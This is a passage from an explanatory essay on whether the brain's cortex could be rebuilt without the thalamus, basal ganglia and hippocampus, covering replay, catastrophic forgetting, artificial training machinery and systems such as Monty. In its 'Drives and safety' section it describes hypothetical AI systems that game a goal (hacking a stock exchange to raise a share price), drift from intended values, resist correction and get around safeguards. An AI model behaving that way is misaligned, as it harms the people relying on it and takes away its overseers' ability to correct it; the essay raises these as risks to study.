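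*Learning to reinforcement learn*, an earlier paper on this method, points out that the learning procedure that develops inside the network can be quite different from the one that trained it, and that the new procedure uses the structure the training tasks share. This makes it fast on similar tasks, but it could fail if that structure changed. If the reward moved to the other picture after every success, for instance, the network in the invented example would choose the wrong picture on the next trial.

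If the theory is right, a loop can be needed to learn an ability but not to use it. The prefrontal cortex would need dopamine to learn how to learn, but could then solve new problems of a familiar kind without changing its connections further. An engineer could train such a network in advance and then remove the training program, though the network would still need feedback on whether each choice succeeded.

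The simulation doesn't show that a real prefrontal cortex could do this alone. The network is a single set of connected neurons, and its feedback could represent connections within the cortex, loops through the thalamus and striatum, or both. Freezing the connections shows only that the network no longer needs the program that adjusted them. Researchers could test the theory by training animals for a long time on many similar problems, then blocking changes in their prefrontal synapses. If the theory is right, the animals should still learn new problems of that kind quickly but have trouble with a different kind.

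### A fast learner that trains a slow one

McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed the best-known theory of the hippocampus as a separate learner, complementary learning systems, in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (1995). In this theory, an experience changes synapses a lot in the hippocampus but only a little in the cortex. Later, when the person rests, sleeps or recalls the experience, the hippocampus recreates the original pattern of activity in the cortex, and the cortical synapses change a little more each time. McClelland and colleagues therefore describe the hippocampus as the cortex's "teacher" as well as a store of memories.

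Experiments on rats support part of this account. Damage to the hippocampus within a day of learning left some rats performing at chance, while rats whose damage came later did much better. This makes more sense if the cortical memory grows stronger over the days after learning than if the cortex stores a complete memory at the start and the hippocampus just holds a second copy that fades.

Researchers had also recorded from 50 to 100 hippocampal neurons at once in rats. Neurons that fired together while a rat explored also tended to fire together when it slept afterwards, but not when it slept beforehand. This suggests that the hippocampus replays recent experience. In 1995, however, McClelland and colleagues acknowledged that there was little direct evidence that the replay recreated patterns in the cortex.

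The hippocampus probably stores a compressed summary of cortical activity rather than a full copy. McClelland and colleagues think so because the entorhinal cortex is small compared with all the areas that send signals to it. Fibres back to the cortex, together with connections within the cortex, would expand the summary again. If so, another person's cortex could make little use of it. An engineer could avoid this problem by storing the original sights and sounds, but that would need much more memory.

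### Why new facts can erase old ones

The cortex would not need a teacher if it could store each new fact immediately and permanently. McClelland and colleagues explain the difficulty using artificial networks. A very small network can show the problem. It has three inputs, for "bird", "robin" and "penguin", and its output should be 1 for an animal that flies and 0 for one that doesn't. A robin is then (1,1,0) with a target of 1, and a penguin is (1,0,1) with a target of 0. The output is the sum of the weights of the active inputs, and each weight changes by

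Δw = η · (target − output) · x

With η at 0.5, one presentation corrects the whole error, because each animal activates two inputs.

| Training so far | Weights for bird, robin, penguin | Output for robin | Output for penguin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Robin | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Then penguin | 0.25, 0.5, −0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Then robin | 0.375, 0.625, −0.25 | 1 | 0.125 |
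| Then penguin | 0.3125, 0.625, −0.3125 | 0.9375 | 0 |
| Many more alternations | 1/3, 2/3, −1/3 | 1 | 0 |

Training on the penguin lowers the network's output for the robin from 1, the correct value, to 0.75. If training keeps alternating between the two animals, the network reaches weights that are right for both. It has to be trained on the robin again, even though it had already learned the right answer for it.

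The weight for "bird" causes the damage, but it also lets the network generalize. After learning only about the robin, the network gave the penguin an output of 0.5, a sensible guess for an unfamiliar bird. If the animals had no inputs in common, learning about the penguin couldn't damage what the network had learned about the robin, but the network would also have no basis for a guess about the penguin. According to the theory, the brain can both generalize and keep old memories because it has two systems. The hippocampus uses patterns that overlap little, so it can store new events quickly without disturbing old ones. The cortex uses patterns that overlap more, so it can generalize, but it has to learn slowly from a mixture of old and new examples.

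McClelland and colleagues found the same effect in a larger network that had learned facts about plants and animals. They then taught it that penguins are birds that swim but can't fly. When they trained it on only the penguin, the network learned quickly but began to treat all animals, and to some extent plants, as swimmers that can't fly. When they mixed the penguin with the old examples, it learned more slowly but forgot very little.

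In another simulation, a network learned one list of word pairs and then a second list with the same cue words. It lost almost all of the first list before it got anything right on the second. People who learned two such lists could still recall more than half of the first after mastering the second. This fits the idea that people have an additional learning system, although they also differ from a small artificial network in many other ways.

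A network that learned to play video games such as Space Invaders used this kind of replay. It stored recent moments of play and replayed them in mixed order, so that no single run of play dominated its learning. Kumaran, who later updated the theory with Hassabis and McClelland (2016), told R&D World that the theory had inspired part of the network. Wang and Halassa doubt that replay is the whole answer, because people keep learning new skills all their lives, and storing and replaying old examples takes more resources as the number of situations grows.

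A replay system also needs a way to choose what to replay and when to stop. Suppose someone waits 9, 10 and 11 minutes on three visits to a café, then 18 minutes on the fourth because the coffee machine is broken. Averaging the four memories gives an expected wait of 12 minutes. If the hippocampus replays only the fourth visit until the cortex reproduces it exactly, the cortex will expect to wait 18 minutes next time, which is a worse prediction than before. Transfer to the cortex therefore helps prediction when it preserves what experiences have in common, but can harm it when it preserves details specific to one of them. It may still be worth keeping the memory of the broken machine in the hippocampus.

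### Separate rules, shared training data

In all these theories, the cortical learning rule can be stated without the rules for the other structures. But that rule alone isn't enough to predict what the cortex will learn, because each structure's output affects what the others learn from. The cortex sends the basal ganglia information about the animal's situation. The basal ganglia influence where the animal goes and therefore what sensory input the cortex receives next. The hippocampus stores some of those experiences and sends them back to the cortex.

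The actions that the basal ganglia select can change what a cortical neuron learns, even when its learning rule stays the same. Suppose that the single neuron from Doya's rule is active on every trip through a maze, and that its input is 1 when the animal turns left and 0 when it turns right. With a small learning rate, the strength of the synapse settles near the proportion of left turns. If the basal ganglia select left nine times out of ten, it settles near 0.9. If the food moves and they select left only twice in ten, it falls towards 0.2.

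This would matter less to an engineer who wants only the rule, since the trained connections would come from experience anyway. But it makes the rule harder to test. A real cortex learns from the experience of an animal that seeks food and avoids danger, so a correct cortical rule could look useless if the engineer trained it on random wandering. Mistakes can also spread between structures. If the cortex fails to distinguish two kinds of berry, the basal ganglia can't learn to prefer the sweeter kind, so the animal may never pick enough of it for the cortex to learn the difference.

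Dividing the brain into separate learners also leaves some functions unassigned. Doya acknowledges that his theory doesn't explain how the brain picks the right combination of cortical, basal ganglia and cerebellar circuits for a new task, or how it sets the speed of learning, the discount on future rewards and the amount of random exploration. He suggests that other widely released chemicals, such as noradrenaline and serotonin, might control these settings. The boundary of the hippocampal system is also uncertain. McClelland and colleagues note that the perirhinal cortex is anatomically part of the neocortex but seems to belong at least partly to the hippocampal system, and that it may learn at an intermediate speed.

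An engineer with a working model of the combined system could test how much the cortex depends on the thalamus, basal ganglia and hippocampus. The engineer would record every input to the model's cortex during training, then train two untrained copies of the cortex alone, one with only the recorded sensory input and the other with the recorded signals from the other three structures as well. If both copies learned equally well, the other structures had mattered only for the experiences they produced, and a good set of training data could replace them. If only the second copy learned well, the cortex had needed signals to particular neurons at particular moments, and the engineer would still have to build something that could produce those signals for a new task.

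## Artificial systems and what a reconstruction would have to specify

Nobody has a faithful model of the whole system on which to run that test. But engineers have built many artificial networks that learn, and they know exactly what each one contains. Loeb (2023) traces the most successful kind to models of purely cortical circuits in *Remembrance of things perceived*. These networks have no counterpart to the thalamus, yet they recognize objects, follow speech and win strategic games. Byrnes points out in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* that engineers can train one design, the transformer, to produce text, images, music or commands for a robot's motors.

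A general cortical algorithm would have to be versatile in the same way, and the transformer shows that a learner can be this versatile without copying the brain's loops. It is much weaker evidence about the cortex, which may learn by different rules. A network also needs a training procedure outside itself.

### The machinery around a network

While a network learns to continue sentences, a separate program does several other jobs. A loss function measures how badly the network did:

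L = −ln p

Here p is the probability that the network gave to the word that actually came next. If p is 0.25, the loss is 1.39, and if p rises to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69. For each connection, the optimizer then uses the slope s, which is how steeply the loss rises as the connection gets stronger, to adjust its strength w:

w_new = w_old − η · s

With a slope of 2 and a learning rate η of 0.01, the connection weakens by 0.02.

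The program also stores the training examples and presents them in mixed order. Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, explain that a random sample gives a reasonable estimate of the correction that the whole collection would produce. A long run of similar examples does not, and it can damage earlier learning, as in the small network that learned about robins and penguins. Everyday experience comes in such runs. For example, a person who spends the morning in a kitchen sees many kitchen objects and few trees.

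Each of these jobs has a possible counterpart in the brain:

| Job | What does it in an artificial system | What might do it in the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Defining an error | Loss function | Comparison of a prediction with the outcome, perhaps in the pulvinar |
| Correcting each connection | Optimizer | Rules at cortical synapses, perhaps with help from the thalamus |
| Storing and mixing examples | Data files and a shuffling program | Hippocampus |
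| Scoring results | Reward program or human judges | Brainstem, basal ganglia and dopamine |
| Setting the speed of learning | A schedule that an engineer chooses | Acetylcholine and other widely released chemicals |

One can read this table as support for rebuilding only the cortex. A loss function can take one line of code, a computer can shuffle files without anything like a hippocampus, and the same few optimizers work for text and for images. If tools this simple can replace the loops, an engineer could treat the functions of the rest of the brain as routine tasks.

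But the learning rule is in the optimizer, so someone who studied only the network because they thought it was the part that learns would miss the algorithm. The same could be true of someone who studies only the cortical sheet.

Both readings can be right, because a job can be easy to program and still be essential. Artificial networks can't show where the brain's counterpart of the optimizer is, which is the question that matters for the cortex. Their optimizers use backpropagation, which sends each error backwards through copies of the forward connections. Byrnes reports wide agreement that neurons can't do this literally, although researchers have proposed many mechanisms with a similar effect.

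He also describes a way for a brain to avoid much of the problem, called pattern separation. Many small neurons first combine the inputs at random, through connections that needn't learn, and a single layer of adjustable synapses then picks out the useful combinations. Imagine that a berry is poisonous if it is red and hard or green and soft. No set of weights on "red" and "soft" alone can sort the berries. If one of the random combinations happens to respond only to red, soft berries, the sum

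red + soft − 2 · (red and soft)

is 1 for the poisonous berries and 0 for the safe ones. Only the last layer has to learn, so one error signal that reaches all its synapses is enough. Byrnes thinks that this happens in layer 4 of many cortical areas, as well as in the hippocampus and cerebellum. If he is right, those areas could get by with a much simpler teaching signal than an artificial network needs. But random combinations become a wasteful way to find useful features as the number of inputs grows, so this is unlikely to be all that the cortex does.

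### Systems with brain-like parts

Other engineers copy some of the brain's organization. The Thousand Brains Project, which grew out of Hawkins's theory, has built a system called Monty. *The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) describes Monty's three kinds of component: sensor modules, which process raw input from a small patch of the world; learning modules, which play the role of cortical columns; and a motor system, which moves the sensors. They all exchange messages in one format, which gives features and their position and orientation in space.

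Each learning module, like a column in Hawkins's theory, stores what its sensor detects at each location on an object, and several modules can vote on what the object is. If one module's evidence fits a mug or a bowl and another's fits a mug or a tin, they can together identify the mug without moving their sensors again.

Monty rotates incoming signals to match the stored object, which is one proposed job of the thalamus, but none of its components corresponds to the basal ganglia or the hippocampus. Leadholm and colleagues leave learning from reward to future research. Monty can work without replay because learning about a new object changes only the relevant model. Storing models separately usually makes it harder to generalize, and Monty relies on the shared geometry of its models to reduce that problem.

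Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty on identifying objects from a standard collection of household items and determining their orientation. They report that it generalized well, grouped objects by overall shape, detected symmetries without instruction, and learned new objects quickly without forgetting old ones. Hawkins and colleagues add that it handled unfamiliar rotations. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested their ideas about objects made of other objects, such as a mug with a logo, in a computer model.

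This is reasonable evidence that column-like modules with a rotation step can learn the shapes of objects. It is only weak evidence about whether real columns work this way, because Monty's designers were free to depart from biology wherever engineering offered something better. For example, its object models are explicit three-dimensional graphs, not networks of neurons. Recognizing kitchenware also falls far short of the project's aim of building a system that can do anything the neocortex can.

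A model of the visual cortex by Dileep George and colleagues stays closer to the anatomy. As Loeb describes it, connections within the model's cortex fill in contours that aren't in the image, which reproduces some human illusions. Feedback through its thalamus handles partly hidden objects by treating the object in front as the reason some contours are missing. An engineer could program both steps in the same module. But if the brain divides the work this way, a model of the cortex alone would reproduce the illusions but have trouble with partly hidden objects, such as a cup behind a teapot.

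O'Reilly's models also each include only some of the parts. His vision model joins a cortex to a pulvinar, and his working memory model joins a prefrontal cortex to basal ganglia. Success with such a pair shows that the two parts can work together on the chosen task, but not that the same cortical rule would still work with all the other loops attached.

### Loeb's case for an artificial thalamus

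Loeb thinks artificial networks lack something more general, a way to decide what deserves attention. In his account, the loops between cortex and thalamus determine whether the cortex largely ignores incoming information, processes it in one sensory area, or brings in many other areas, including those that plan a closer look. The basal ganglia set the thresholds for this choice by weighing the consequences of a mistake against those of delay.

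The sorting depends on detecting when the input doesn't fit anything the cortex already knows. Loeb suggests a simple method. When a network sees something familiar, one of its outputs is usually much stronger than the rest, while something new produces weak activity in many outputs. Write c for the strongest output and θ for the threshold. The gate g, which lets the cortex process the input further and learn from it, is then

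g = 0 if c ≥ θ, and g = 1 if c < θ

In a made-up example, a network trained to recognize cups, bowls and spoons might give a cup match scores of 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01. If the threshold θ is 0.9, the gate shuts and the network's memories don't change. A whisk might score 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the gate opens and the network can learn about it. Someone picking mushrooms should have a higher threshold, perhaps 0.99, because a mistake could be fatal. They would then need to look again after a match of 0.96.

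Loeb proposes that this gate protects old memories by preventing unnecessary changes to them, instead of repairing them later through replay. It would also explain some human errors. A proofreader who expects "receive" may miss a misspelling because the match was good enough for the thalamus to cut off further processing.

Loeb suggests that when something new and important happens, the thalamus strengthens the cortical synapses active at that moment. Spontaneous thalamic activity later recreates that pattern of activity, so the cortex can learn from it gradually. This would give the thalamus part of the role that most theories assign to the hippocampus.

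Loeb's other proposals concern exploration. Consider someone who feels a round object in the dark that is equally likely to be a tennis ball or an orange. Rolling it won't help, because both roll. Rubbing it will, if a tennis ball feels fuzzy 90 per cent of the time and an orange 10 per cent. After one fuzzy touch, the probability of a tennis ball is

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

A second, independent fuzzy touch raises the probability to about 0.99. Choosing each test in this way can greatly reduce the training needed. Twenty yes-or-no observations have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations, but the person needs to store only 20 probabilities for each kind of object. That works only if the observations are independent once the object's identity is fixed, which is often untrue of real objects.

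Most of this was still hypothesis when Loeb wrote, and his list of AI's weaknesses dates from 2023, which is a long time ago in this field. His examples also weaken the case for copying the thalamus itself, because he cites an artificial network that already compares its expectations with incoming data to control its learning, without any thalamic anatomy. His argument is stronger as advice to people who want to understand human intelligence. They should want a model that misreads the misspelt word, even though this is a fault that someone who only wants a better machine would remove.

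### How long the job might take

Byrnes is more optimistic about the individual parts. He thinks the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, which make up about 90 per cent of the human brain's volume, all start out useless to the animal and learn everything they do. His "cortex" includes the hippocampus, and he thinks one of the main functions of the thalamus is to form part of the cortical learning and inference algorithms. His argument therefore covers more than the cortical sheet, as it did in his earlier post.

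He gives several reasons to expect simplicity. People invented quantum mechanics, which nothing in their ancestors' lives prepared them for. An algorithm could invent such a theory if it relied on very general regularities, such as patterns recurring and things consisting of other things, but he can't see how a collection of special tricks could. The brain's large-scale wiring may be complicated, with perhaps 180 distinct cortical areas, but engineers could copy it from the neuroscience literature. They might not need all of it, since some infants recover fully from brain damage and some adults live independently without a cerebellum.

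Byrnes also notes that the six-layered neocortex gradually changes into simpler, three-layered cortex, the type found in the hippocampus. He would expect this if both run the same algorithm with different settings, because two unrelated algorithms would have no useful intermediates between them. If he is right, someone who worked out the neocortex's algorithm would already understand much of the hippocampus. However, gradual changes in tissue are only indirect evidence of a shared algorithm, for the same reason that similar wiring is.

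Byrnes doesn't rule out that researchers will understand these learning systems well enough within 20 years, or even 5, but says it could also take 100. His estimate doesn't cover the brainstem and hypothalamus, or the work of building and training the finished system. His reasons are better evidence that the principles are simple than that researchers will find them soon. Even if a learning rule is simple, researchers still have to identify it, and much of the evidence from synapses is consistent with several rules.

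### Drives and safety

In Byrnes's account, the brainstem and hypothalamus matter because they supply motivation. Hawkins thinks engineers can leave most of this out. In a 2021 book, he compared the neocortex to a map, which can show how to reach a place but doesn't provide a motive for going there. Hunger, fear and ambition come from older parts of the brain, he argued, so a machine with only an artificial neocortex wouldn't develop them unless its designers added them. He also expected designers to build in safeguards, as carmakers do with automatic brakes.

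Byrnes agrees that intelligence and goals are separate, and that a map has no goals, but he replies that people will want machines that act. A robot meant to build a base on Mars has to prefer plans that lead to a base over plans that don't, so something has to judge its plans. Even thinking may require such judgment, because someone working on a hard problem has to drop dead ends and return to promising ideas. Byrnes doubts that a system trained only to predict would become very good at this.

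The judge is difficult to design. If it understood the world as well as the artificial cortex does, it would need a motivation of its own, which would raise the same design problem. If it is simple, it can't interpret the cortex's thoughts. *My computational framework for the brain* gives the example of someone who loses a large bet and can't repay a loan shark. The older brain should respond as if something bad has happened, but it has no concept of a bet or a debt. The genome can't specify the connection in advance either, because learning determines which cortical neurons represent debt. Byrnes later proposed that circuits in the striatum and related areas learn the connection by using cortical activity to predict what the older brain will soon need to respond to.

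The designer's rule might leave out part of what the designer wanted, as when a company tells a machine to raise the company's share price and the machine learns to hack the stock exchange. The values that the machine learns might also drift away from the rule. In either case, a capable machine could resist correction without any instinct for self-preservation. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid hearing an order to bring tea, because the coffee would then never arrive. A simple safeguard might fail if the machine is able to get around it and its goals give it a reason to.

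Hawkins's position is reasonable for a system that only answers questions about the world, but weaker for one that makes and carries out plans, as his own project is designed to do. Monty's learning modules already send proposed goals to its motor system. So far these goals serve only to identify objects, an aim the designers chose, and a household robot would need many more aims. Byrnes's warnings rest on reasoning about machines that don't yet exist.

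The disagreement also affects which research should come first. In the earlier post, which he partly retracted in 2022, Byrnes argued that researchers should work out how the older parts of the brain steer the cortex before they work out the cortical algorithm, if they should work out that algorithm at all. If the cortex is easy to study by itself, engineers could finish a powerful learner long before anyone knows how to give it safe goals.

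### The specification

Even if the cortex depended on nothing else, its learning rule wouldn't be a complete specification. An engineer would also need the other things that, in Byrnes's view, the genome supplies, such as the large-scale wiring. Different areas may also learn to predict different signals and receive different dopamine signals, or none. Each kind of dependence adds to the list:

| Dependence on another structure | What the engineer must also specify | What the engineer can leave out |
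|---|---|---|
| Input | The content, timing and order of its signals | How the structure produces them |
| Learning | How its signals depend on cortical activity, how it changes with experience, and when it allows learning | The structure itself, once the cortex has nothing more to learn |
| Operating | What it does to each signal, how long that takes, and what it retains between signals | Only biological details that don't affect these |

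If the cortex needs the hippocampus only for input, a replay program of the kind described earlier might be enough. But if the cortex also needs it to recall particular events, the engineer must build a way for a partial reminder, such as a smell, to retrieve the rest of the memory while the cortex is working.

The list can grow faster than the number of structures, because it also has to include the connections between them. Four structures that all exchange signals have 4 × 3 = 12 one-way links, and a fifth would add eight more. Loeb thinks the interactions are the real difficulty. He compares the brain to the central processor of an early computer, in which some circuits fetch data and others do calculations. He argues that someone who understood each type of circuit separately would have little idea what the computer could do.

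The comparison also offers some hope, because engineers do design such circuits separately, by agreeing in advance on what signals will pass between them. Monty's designers likewise gave every module the same message format. But evolution did not require the brain's signals to be so orderly, and their meaning can change as brain structures keep learning.

A small example shows how much trouble that can cause. Two learners have strengths a and b, and their joint output, a × b, should be 1. Both start at 0.5, so the output is 0.25. Each then moves to 2, which would make the output exactly 1 if the other stayed at 0.5. Because both move, the output jumps to 4. Each then applies the same rule and returns to 0.5, and the cycle repeats forever.

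Slowing one of them down solves the problem, which came entirely from their interaction, and requires only one extra number. If b moves only a tenth of the way each time, the output goes from 0.25 to 1.3, then 0.98, then 1.00. A fast hippocampus and a slow cortex may avoid a similar problem in the same way. An engineer would therefore have to specify how fast the structures learn relative to one another, and experiments on either one alone wouldn't reveal the right ratio.
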